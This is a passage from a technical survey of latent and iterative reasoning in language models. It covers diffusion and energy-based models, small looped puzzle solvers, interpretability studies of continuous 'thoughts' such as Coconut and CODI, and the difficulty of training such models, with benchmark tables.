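According to Rudraraju's blog post *Energy-Based Transformers*, no independent lab had published a replication within ten months of the paper's appearance. The closest thing to a larger test is *OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), which describes models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. These models move an internal vector towards lower energy, then generate the next token from it. After pretraining on the web corpus DCLM, the largest averaged 44.7 per cent on 19 sets of questions, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary transformer of the same depth. This result is encouraging for the architecture, but the model took only one energy step per token, so whether longer revision helps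 remains open.

### Filling in blanks in any order

Diffusion models learn to undo damage to their training data. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called LLaDA in this way from scratch, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, they draw a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and blank out each token with probability $t$. The model sees the remaining words on both sides and predicts all the missing ones at once. Its loss is

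$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{M}]\, \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ is the damaged version and M marks a blank, so only the blanks count.

To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks. Suppose there are eight blanks and the model has four rounds. In the first round it predicts all eight tokens, keeps the two it is most confident about and blanks out the rest. It then predicts the other six again, using those two as context, and so on until nothing is blank. Only tokens pass from one round to the next, so every intermediate draft is readable. The model can fix the end of an answer before the beginning, but it doesn't change a token it has kept.

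Across six standard tests, LLaDA did about as well overall as left-to-right models that the same team trained on the same data. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor trained on 12 trillion tokens scored 14.5 points higher than LLaDA on a test of competition maths.

Most of the evidence that a model can reason this way comes from planning problems. *Dream 7B* (2025) introduced a diffusion model that starts from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model, so the two are unusually easy to compare. Each model saw a few solved examples and had no special training for the tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In trip planning, it must fit stays in several cities to the available flights. The scores below are in per cent.

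| Test | Dream 7B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Countdown | 16.0 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Trip planning | 17.8 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 70.9 | 78.9 | 55.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.5 | 65.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 |

Both diffusion models beat both left-to-right models on all three planning tests, while Dream was slightly behind Qwen on grade-school maths and general knowledge. In one Countdown problem, the models had to make 41 from 81, 84, 82 and 42. Qwen began with 84 − 81 = 3 and 82 − 42 = 40, which left it with 40 ÷ 3. Dream answered 82 − 81 = 1, 84 − 1 = 83, 83 − 42 = 41. Dream's first subtraction makes sense only given the last one, and a diffusion model can work on both at the same time.

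The Sudoku score is less impressive than it looks, because the published example is a 4×4 grid. The left-to-right models also had little chance to reason. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), which follows Dream's test procedure, reports answer lengths of 24 tokens for Sudoku and 32 for Countdown. That is enough for a grid or a few equations, but not for written trial and error. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a diffusion model is better at producing a tightly constrained answer directly.

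### Drafts that are partly vectors

When LLaDA blanks out an uncertain word, it discards what it had computed about that word. Some newer diffusion models keep this information in vectors. CADD (continuously augmented discrete diffusion) pairs the tokens with noisy vectors, so a blank still holds some information about what belongs there. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) adapts LLaDA so that each position holds a noisy vector throughout. The vectors become less noisy from round to round, and the model converts them to words only at the end, so its intermediate drafts are not text.

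DiffusionGemma keeps both text and vectors. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind made it by retraining Gemma 4, a left-to-right model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. It works on blocks of 256 tokens and starts each block from random tokens instead of blanks. In every round it does the following:

1. It predicts probabilities for every position in the block.
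2. It accepts tokens in order of certainty, until their combined entropy reaches a limit, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else.
3. It forms a soft token at each position from the predicted probabilities and passes it through a small network into the next round.

The next round therefore receives the model's uncertainty about each position as well as the draft token. Accepted tokens can still change in later rounds. The model stops when its predictions are nearly certain and its top choices stay the same for two rounds in a row. This takes about 12 rounds on average, out of a maximum of 48. The model then makes the block permanent and starts the next one.

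The report gives an example of a correction that a left-to-right model can't make. Asked to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to state the answer before the reasoning, Gemma 4 wrote −1, went through the steps, and had to add a correction at the end. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25, the right answer, as it filled in the steps below.

People can read the text of each draft but not the vectors. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that the information between rounds can pass through readable tokens without loss of performance.

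### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Two small models from 2025 use repeated revision only to solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) describe it as two coupled recurrent modules that update at different speeds. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces them with one 7-million-parameter network that alternates between updating a hidden working state and updating its current answer. For Sudoku, the answer covers all 81 cells, and any of them can change on any pass.

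InfiLoop, introduced in October 2026, builds on TRM. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its predecessors on hard 9×9 Sudokus, 30×30 mazes and the two ARC-AGI tests. Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. The scores are in per cent.

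| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9 | 87.4 | 49.1 | 13.6 |

None of these ARC-AGI scores is a record. DeepSeek R1 dates from early 2025, and leading general-purpose models have since passed every figure in those two columns by a wide margin. Even among small solvers, a 14-million-parameter model called URM scored higher than InfiLoop on both tests, with at least 53.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 public evaluation tasks, so each task counts for nearly a percentage point. When Li and colleagues ran a released version of TRM, it scored 4.6 per cent instead of 7.8.

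The small solvers also had training that the language model lacked. InfiLoop learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 variations made by swapping digits and flipping the grid. It would have to be retrained for any other task.

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, examined which parts of HRM mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two-speed design that gives the model its name. The outer loop, in which the model refines its previous answer, contributed far more. So did training on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, which suggests that HRM learned those particular tasks more than a general skill at finding rules.

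Repeated passes help more on some tasks than others. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several recursive solvers with a network that makes no repeated passes. The recursive solvers were far better on Sudoku and mazes, but the plain network was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. In a Sudoku, each digit filled in can determine others, so later passes can build on earlier ones. An ARC task depends more on finding the rule.

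### Keeping a solution once it is found

TRM passes its newest state to the next round in full, even if it is no better than the last one. Li and colleagues trained a version of TRM on the same schedule as InfiLoop and then kept both running. TRM's accuracy on Sudoku peaked at 62.2 per cent after 468 layers, counting repeats, then fell to 58.1 per cent by 1,872 layers. After 36 more updates, TRM no longer had the right answer to 19.7 per cent of the puzzles that both models had solved, because it kept changing cells that were already right.

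InfiLoop instead moves only part of the way towards each new state:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the state so far, $z_t$ is the newly computed one, and $\gamma_t$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. In TRM, the fraction is always 1. InfiLoop computes it by comparing a learned score for the new state with the scores of earlier states, giving older scores less weight. The fraction averaged about 0.40 while the model was searching, jumped to 0.91 on the update that completed the puzzle, and then fell to 0.56. After 36 more updates, every solved puzzle was still solved.

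Although nobody trained the score to recognise correct boards, it behaves much like an energy with its sign reversed, in that it is higher when a board has fewer wrong cells. Its median was 7.25 for fully correct boards, 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells, and below zero for boards with 33. This shows that a network trained only to revise its drafts can evidently also learn to judge them.

Further passes helped InfiLoop only slightly. On a sample of test puzzles, it solved 92.4 per cent after 3,744 layers and 92.7 per cent after 24,960, with nearly seven times the computation. Both results are below the 97.9 per cent in the main comparison, which Li and colleagues measured for the complete system. The loss of solved puzzles may also depend on training, since a TRM trained with its original recipe reached 83.7 per cent at 24,960 layers.

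Forcing a solver to settle sooner can make it worse. Park and Rusch studied FPRM, a related model that stops when its state no longer changes. Its state swings back and forth near a solution, and removing that swing made the model settle faster without changing the answer. Suppressing the swing before the answer had stabilised made the model worse, so some of that motion was part of the search. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) instead borrows from diffusion, training a looped solver to recover solutions from noisy versions of them. The resulting solver improves on TRM on all four tests.

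### From puzzles to ordinary language

DiffusionGemma is the most direct test of whether revising a draft helps with open-ended problems, because the same weights can also generate text from left to right. It writes a chain of thought in both modes. The table shows scores in per cent, with Gemma 4 for comparison.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, revising blocks | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
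|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Revising whole blocks made the model about five times as fast as Gemma 4, even when Gemma used a method for drafting several tokens ahead. But it made the answers worse on every test, by 15 points on competition maths. These results don't settle how well diffusion models can reason, because this one began as a left-to-right model, had comparatively little retraining, and learned to finish in few rounds and keep its reasoning short. They do show that being able to change earlier words doesn't automatically improve reasoning.

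Revising a whole draft doesn't automatically help with puzzles either. Before fine-tuning on Sudokus, DiffusionGemma solved none of those in the report's test, using about 41 rounds per puzzle. After fine-tuning, it solved 84.4 per cent in about 11 rounds. The report doesn't include a score for a left-to-right model with the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of that success comes from diffusion.

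Dream's advantage was similarly narrow. After instruction tuning, it scored 81.0 per cent on GSM8K and 39.2 on competition maths, while Qwen2.5 scored 91.6 and 75.5. Part of that gap comes from reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 received.

Puzzles suit this kind of reasoning partly because each has one right answer of known size. A request for a paragraph has many good answers, and a draft halfway between two of them may be bad. The hand-made energy has this problem, since 3 and 7 are both solutions but their average, 5, is the worst guess between them. Gladstone and colleagues report that their models struggle with data that has many good answers, probably because training tends to produce an energy with a single valley.

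Diffusion models face a related difficulty because they choose each token in a round independently of the others chosen in that round. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit, the draft may briefly read "New Angeles". Later rounds can repair such clashes, but only inside the current block. DiffusionGemma's responses in its speed tests averaged about 4,000 tokens, or some 16 blocks, and the model cannot correct a mistake in the first block once it has moved on to later ones.

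## What do the hidden reasoning states contain?

In small models that do arithmetic in vectors, some vectors hold intermediate results that people can read, and swapping those vectors can change the answer predictably. The best evidence that one vector can hold several candidate steps at once comes from small models trained from scratch on a single puzzle. On the logic tests where Coconut did best, models give almost the same answers without their continuous thoughts. Small looped models can work through a problem step by step as they repeat their layers, but a search for such steps in the language model Huginn found little evidence of them.

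### Reading a state, probing it and changing it

The simplest tool for reading hidden states is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, which Wu and colleagues used on soft tokens. Coconut outputs no words during its latent steps, but passing a latent thought through the model's output layer shows which words the model would have output.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, so she spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 minutes on sudokus, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70 minutes.

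| Vector | Some of its ten most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | "whereas", "plus" |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70 |

Projection finds only content that matches single tokens. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on many examples to predict something such as the first intermediate result from the hidden state, can find more. A probe may pick up patterns that have little to do with the model, so careful studies train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its score from the first one's.

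Neither tool shows that the model uses what it stores. The model computes each state from the whole question, so a state can contain the first sum even if the layers that produce the answer don't use it. To test whether they do, researchers have to remove a state or replace it with one from another question, then check whether the answer changes.

Interventions can also mislead. A model that still answers correctly after researchers remove its hidden reasoning states may have computed the answer another way, and replacing a state may change the answer simply by disrupting the computation. The most convincing result is therefore a change to a specific wrong answer that the researchers predicted.

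### Coconut's apparent search

Hao and colleagues claimed that Coconut's thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. They ended latent mode early and measured how likely the model was to name each category next. In the problem about Tom, who is both a terpus and a dumpus, the candidates after one thought are those two categories. After two thoughts, they are categories one link further on, such as brimpus and fompus. The model spread its probability over several candidates at first, then concentrated it on those that led to the right answer.

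Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a model that doesn't feed its hidden states back as input. They trained it in Coconut's stages, with pause tokens in place of the thoughts. They also trained a Coconut model with feedback, but took 30 per cent of its training examples from the wrong stage. This model showed the reverse pattern, in which the probability of the right categories started high and fell. The apparent search therefore depends on the training schedule and doesn't require feedback.

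They then removed all the thoughts at test time. The table shows accuracy in per cent for GPT-2 models on ProsQA and GSM8k.

| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | GSM8k | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause tokens, same stages | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

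On ProsQA, only the model with mixed stages lost more than a fraction of a point. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found similar results in four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, which lost at most one point. When they projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the final answer dominated from the start, whereas in a model that wrote its steps, the next category dominated until the last step. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it from thought to thought. Hao and colleagues may have missed this because their test made the model name the next step rather than the answer.

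Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts. On ProsQA and the easier logic test ProntoQA, Coconut and CODI models needed at most 4 per cent of their thoughts, on average, before the answer stopped changing. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98 per cent of those steps.

Hao and colleagues' results with pause tokens had already suggested that Coconut's advantage on ProsQA came mainly from training, and a later comparison supports this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, with written steps and with continuous thoughts, so all three modes had the same training data. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 version scored 94.2 per cent both directly and with Coconut's continuous thoughts, and 88.2 per cent with written steps. The model had evidently learned from the written solutions how to answer in one pass.

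ProntoQA may not require a search. In one problem, Max is a vumpus and a lorpus, and only the vumpus category leads to the answer. That category also has more onward links, so the prompt mentions it more often. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that choosing the category with the most onward links at every step solves every problem in the dataset, though they did not show that models use this shortcut.

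### Intermediate results in arithmetic

The clearest evidence of readable steps comes from *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* by Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues. They trained a 1-billion-parameter CODI model and gave it three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Vocabulary projection showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth.

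Cywinski and colleagues then replaced the fifth vector with an average of fifth vectors from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same second result as the original problem, and fell if they had a different one. If the new vector stood for 20, for example, the answer should become 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after receiving a random vector, but still not very often. They point out that the question still led to the original answer.

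To weaken that second route, they obscured the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of the question. Accuracy fell from 55 per cent to almost zero. Restoring the original latent vectors raised it to about 20 per cent, and vectors from other problems with the same two intermediate results worked just as well. The model therefore seems to use the vectors mainly for those results.

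Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions to a wider range of maths problems. They checked whether the numbers in a correct solution appeared, in a possible order, among the ten most probable tokens at each vector. When the model's answer was right, they found a correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When it was wrong, they still found one in 24 to 36 per cent. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases.

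For these figures, the search could take starting numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate for right answers was 65 per cent for the Coconut version of GPT-2 but only 8 to 17 per cent for the other three models, which mostly store the results of calculations and not the numbers that went into them. Longer solutions were also harder to find. For the CODI version of GPT-2, the rate fell from 85 per cent with two steps to 20 per cent with five.

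The hidden states can contain a correct step even when the model gives a wrong answer. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with $100 − $40 = $60. The Coconut model's vectors contained 40 and, more weakly, 60, but 140 was stronger, and the model gave that as its answer because it had added the allowance instead of subtracting it.

A second method, which doesn't need a known solution, changes a number in the problem and checks whether the decoded value changes as expected. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the number 10 also appears. One vector decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed the 5 to a 6, the vector changed to 16, which fits only the first calculation. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, they could confirm every step this way in 67 per cent of right answers if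 all three such checks had to succeed, and in 93 per cent if one was enough. These checks show which calculation produced a vector's value, but not that the model's answer depends on the vector.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found that an intermediate result can stay readable in the hidden states after the model has stopped using it. Their small CODI model repeatedly multiplies by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For 4, 9 and 6, it should get 4 × 9 + 1 = 37 and then 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves 23. They could read the intermediate result (here, 37) from all six latent thoughts. But when they blocked the answer position from all but one of these thoughts, the model kept most of its accuracy only if the remaining thought was one of the first four.

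With four or more calculations, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. When the modulus was prime, the readable steps largely disappeared and accuracy fell. With a modulus of 50, different values can give the same result, since 3 × 10 and 8 × 10 both leave a remainder of 30, and the model then need not keep track of which one occurred. Multiplying by anything except zero under a prime modulus keeps different values apart, so the early numbers continue to matter. Liang and Pan attribute the drop to the difficulty of fitting the whole history into a fixed number of thoughts.

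Readable results also appear without feedback. Aswal and colleagues projected the states of their pause-token model and found correct intermediate results more often than in CODI, although CODI was far more accurate. A readable number is therefore weak evidence of how a model reasons. Cywinski and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because when they swapped in a different stored value, the model gave the matching answer.

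Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more positive, concluding that latent vectors hold compressed but faithful representations of reasoning. According to Aswal and colleagues, Chang and Bai's team found that the early thoughts have the most control over the answer, which fits Liang and Pan's results.

### Several candidates in one vector

Theoretical work shows that a single vector could hold a whole search, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of this in small transformers trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. During the intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours also had substantial probability. Without these steps, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent.

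That drop may overstate how much of the search happens in the thoughts. The model was trained to name the first node after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so removing all the thoughts may have changed the task. Still, the contrast with pretrained models is large, and a 12-layer model trained from scratch, with the same depth and width as GPT-2, also lost most of its accuracy.

Wide vectors helped more than extra layers. With about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with 768 entries per vector scored 96.0 per cent, while a 12-layer model with 320 entries scored 72.4 per cent. The deeper model scored 70.0 per cent without any thoughts, so it hardly used them. The advantage of wide vectors fits the theoretical construction, which needs a separate direction for every candidate.

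Pretraining on text probably works against holding several candidates at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal blends of random tokens to published training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B. At early checkpoints, the final prediction stayed spread over many tokens, but it became steadily more concentrated as training went on. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, however, because small models that first learned to write their steps still held several candidates after switching to latent thoughts.

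A vector that holds several words may not hold several plans. Soft Thinking blends word embeddings, but the blended options were often punctuation marks or prepositions. A blend of "(" and "{", for example, leaves only the formatting undecided. Arithmetic models also showed little sign of parallel work, as Aswal and colleagues rarely found two different intermediate results in the same thought.

### Steps inside a loop

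A looped model doesn't produce separate thoughts, so researchers examine its hidden state after each pass. *Latent Chain-of-Thought* did this for Huginn on problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, with 16 passes and no written steps. If the model worked in order, the intermediate result 6 should become probable first and the answer 7 later. On 67 problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the answer both became more probable quickly in the first few passes, with the answer generally ahead. The intermediate result briefly took the lead around the sixth pass, but the study doesn't establish why.

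The states' apparent content depended heavily on how the researchers read them. After the last of Huginn's four looped layers, projecting the state directly onto the vocabulary gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". Passing the same state through Huginn's two exit layers before projecting it gave digits. For the first looped layer, it was the direct projection that gave digits. The study trained no probes and made no interventions, so it doesn't rule out steps stored in a less obvious form.

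In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found clear steps in much smaller models. The models were given the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to find the node a certain number of links from the start. For example, following four links from node 3 leads through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The training signal never included the intermediate nodes for the question being asked.

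A looped model, which ran a four-layer block eight times, learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer model with the same training settings learned it in none. At a lower learning rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five runs but seemed to solve the task differently. On a four-link problem, a probe of the ordinary model found only the starting node for 25 layers, then all the later nodes between layers 26 and 30. In the looped model, the nodes appeared one after another over successive passes.

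The model's pace depended on the number of passes. With 16 passes for eight links, it usually advanced about one link per pass and finished early. With four passes of a larger block, it covered several links per pass. In one 16-pass run, the model reached the answer even though the probe never found most of the intermediate nodes, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the steps.

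Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these states. Partway through a question, they replaced the model's state with one from another question about the same cycle but with a different starting node. In two of three runs, the model always finished the other question's walk if the swap came after the second pass or later. In the third run, it always did so only if the swap came after the sixth pass or later. When the replacement came from a different cycle, the model combined the two walks as expected in only one of five runs.

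Probes could still detect a node in the hidden states for about two passes after the model had moved past it, even though the model's output layer had already stopped producing it. This is another case where a state contains information the model no longer seems to need.

Huginn may look different because of how it was trained. Sesodia and colleagues trained each model with a fixed number of passes on a task with one correct node at every step. Huginn was trained on general text with a varying number of passes, so nothing in its training favored tying a particular step to a particular pass.

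### Latent steps as spare computation

Models often have more latent steps than they need, even on arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that answers to GSM8K problems stopped changing after 22 to 69 per cent of the latent steps, on average, compared with 91 to 99 per cent of written steps. In Cywinski and colleagues' CODI model, replacing the last two latent steps with random vectors did not lower accuracy.

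Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped reasoning between questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the general knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 60.9 per cent with continuous thoughts from the same question and 61.0 per cent with thoughts from other questions. Swapping written steps instead cut its score from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent. The other three models behaved similarly. But the researchers had trained the thoughts on ProntoQA, which is poor preparation for a general knowledge test, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to use thoughts on the task being tested.

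Removing thoughts can also make them look more important than they are. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent without them, but that model had never been trained to answer such problems directly. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, which were trained in all three modes, Coconut's thoughts improved accuracy by less than one point over direct answers. The results for CODI are mixed. With Llama 3.2 1B, Cywinski and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points on GSM8k and 15.6 on MultiArith, a simpler arithmetic test, but none on common-sense questions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4 points on GSM8k with the same base model and a gain of 5.9 with GPT-2. All of these gains are smaller than the 25-point gap between CODI and a separately trained direct-answer model in the original CODI results.

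Aswal and colleagues argue that models can use their latent thoughts to different degrees. They identified the directions in each thought that most affect the model's error. On arithmetic, deleting those directions lowered accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, deleting them changed nothing, but amplifying them in the Coconut and pause-token models flipped many more answers than amplifying random directions did. So thoughts that a model doesn't need can still affect its answer, at least when researchers make part of them many times stronger than normal.

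## Why is latent reasoning hard to train and scale?

Continuous thoughts are harder to train than written reasoning, where the text supplies every correct step in advance. Without that text, the model must compute the thoughts one after another during training, and no data shows what each should contain. The model may also be unable to use its own hidden states as input, and standard reinforcement learning doesn't apply directly to continuous thoughts. Looped models avoid most of these problems but can become unstable when they run for too many passes. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, but most tests so far have used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

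### Each thought has to wait for the last

When a model trains on a written solution, it processes the question, steps and answer in one forward pass, predicting each token from the correct text before it. But a continuous thought doesn't exist until the model computes it, and each later thought needs the previous one as input.

With six thoughts, Coconut needs seven passes. The first reads the question and produces the first thought, the next five each produce one more, and the last processes the sixth thought and the answer text to compute the loss. In a 32-layer model, the training signal may have to travel back through 7 × 32 = 224 layers instead of 32, and the system has to store intermediate results from every pass until the signal has traveled back.

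Suppose the question has 100 tokens and the answer has 30. If every pass restarts from the beginning of the text, the seven passes process 751 positions, and the results for all of them stay in memory. Reusing the key-value cache cuts this to 136 positions. But the passes still run one at a time, and five of them process a single position each, which leaves most of a GPU idle. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (Özeren and Assenmacher, 2025) reports cutting some experiments short because Coconut trained so slowly, and describes large-scale training as impractical with current methods.

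The full-bandwidth transformer saves time by using Jacobi iteration, which processes all the tokens in a text in parallel and repeats this for a few passes. Each extra pass guarantees exact states for only one more token, so a text of 1,000 tokens could need 1,000 passes to make every state exact. The method works only if the later states become accurate enough after far fewer passes.

Researchers disagree about how many passes that takes. Xiong and colleagues found that a third training pass added almost nothing. In *The Temporal Residual*, models trained with few passes did well when run with that number, but got worse as more passes brought their states closer to the exact ones used to generate text. That method therefore uses six passes. It sends the training signal back through only the last two, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of passes. Both findings may be right, since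 the two designs differ.

*StepJEPA* (2026) avoids the wait differently, by keeping each reasoning step's working vectors separate so that all the steps can train at once. The model still works in sequence when it answers. On GSM8k it averages 9.9 passes per problem: one to read the question, two for each of about 3.3 steps, and the rest for the answer.

### Nothing shows what a thought should contain

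Training text supplies the correct next word at each step, but no dataset has correct vectors for a model's latent thoughts. Coconut trains these thoughts only through the model's error in predicting the text that follows. If the answer is wrong, this error doesn't show which thought caused the mistake.

*SIM-CoT* shows how this can fail in an experiment that trained Coconut with more and more thoughts, added in pairs. Accuracy on grade-school maths generally rose up to four pairs, then fell to 12.5 per cent with five. In the failed model, the thoughts had become nearly identical to one another and had drifted away from the word embeddings. Projecting them onto the vocabulary still gave numbers but almost no operators. The numbers alone don't determine the result, since 12 and 3 could give 36, 15, 9 or 4 depending on the operator.

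SIM-CoT prevents this collapse with a second language model, called the decoder, which it uses only during training. The decoder sees one thought $z_k$ at a time and has to write out the matching step of the written solution. The extra loss is

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi\left(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t}\right)$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of step $k$ and $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. If the second step is 9 × 2 = 18, the decoder can write it reliably only if the second thought contains the multiplication as well as the numbers. Its errors flow back into the thought, so thoughts that stand for different steps have to stay different.

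With GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent, slightly above the 42.7 per cent for written reasoning. Training stayed stable with up to eight pairs of thoughts. Larger models still fell short of written reasoning: with Llama 3.1 8B, CODI with SIM-CoT reached 64.1 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent.

The method also needs solutions that divide neatly into steps, which most text doesn't contain. Coconut's curriculum has the same weakness. When Özeren and Assenmacher removed a fixed 12 tokens for each thought instead of whole steps, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.9 to 7.5 per cent.

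### A hidden state is an unfamiliar input

A model's last layer produces vectors for predicting the next word, but its first layer is trained to take word embeddings as input. When Özeren and Assenmacher had an untrained Qwen model take a single latent step, it produced strings of brackets and word fragments. The mismatch tends to be worse in larger models with separate input and output matrices.

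Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, reduce the mismatch by mixing the hidden state $h$ with a soft token $e_{\text{pred}}$:

$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.6. If the hidden state is (6, −4) and the soft token is (1.1, 0.5), the next input is (4.04, −2.2). The soft token always lies in the region spanned by the word embeddings, so the next input is at most 60 per cent as far from that region as the raw hidden state is.

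Their model mostly generates ordinary text and inserts these vectors where its next-word prediction is uncertain. They tested the effect of replacing the mixtures with other inputs. The table shows average accuracy (%) on four sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Inserted between the words | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| Raw hidden states | 44.4 | 45.3 |
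| Pause tokens | 41.1 | 61.6 |
| Nothing (written CoT) | 50.5 | 61.7 |

In the 8B model, raw hidden states performed much worse than tokens with no content. Adding a small network that translates hidden states into the input space raised the mixture's score further, to 70.3. The model still wrote about three-quarters as much text as in ordinary written reasoning, so the latent thoughts added to the written steps more than they replaced them.

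Liu and colleagues found a second kind of collapse. After two steps, Coconut's thoughts for 20 different problems had converged on almost the same points, so they could contain little information about any particular problem. The mixtures were still distinct after six steps.

The mismatch doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Coconut scored 32.7 per cent on GSM8K in Liu and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, but 76.1 per cent in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, which used Qwen3-8B. The base models differ, and Liu and colleagues trained on only about 7,500 problems, so a stronger model or more training may overcome much of the mismatch.

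### How do you reward a vector?

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to improve written reasoning, often with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which reinforces the choices made in above-average attempts at a question. This requires attempts that differ and a probability for each choice, and Coconut's thoughts provide neither. The same question always leads to the same thoughts, so unless the answer's wording varies, every attempt gets the same score and none is above average. The model also assigns no probability to a thought, because it computes a single vector rather than choosing among several.

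Random noise can solve both problems. If the model computes the thought $l$ and noise turns it into $\hat{l}$, the probability density of the vector actually used is

$$\pi(\hat{l}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat{l} - l\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

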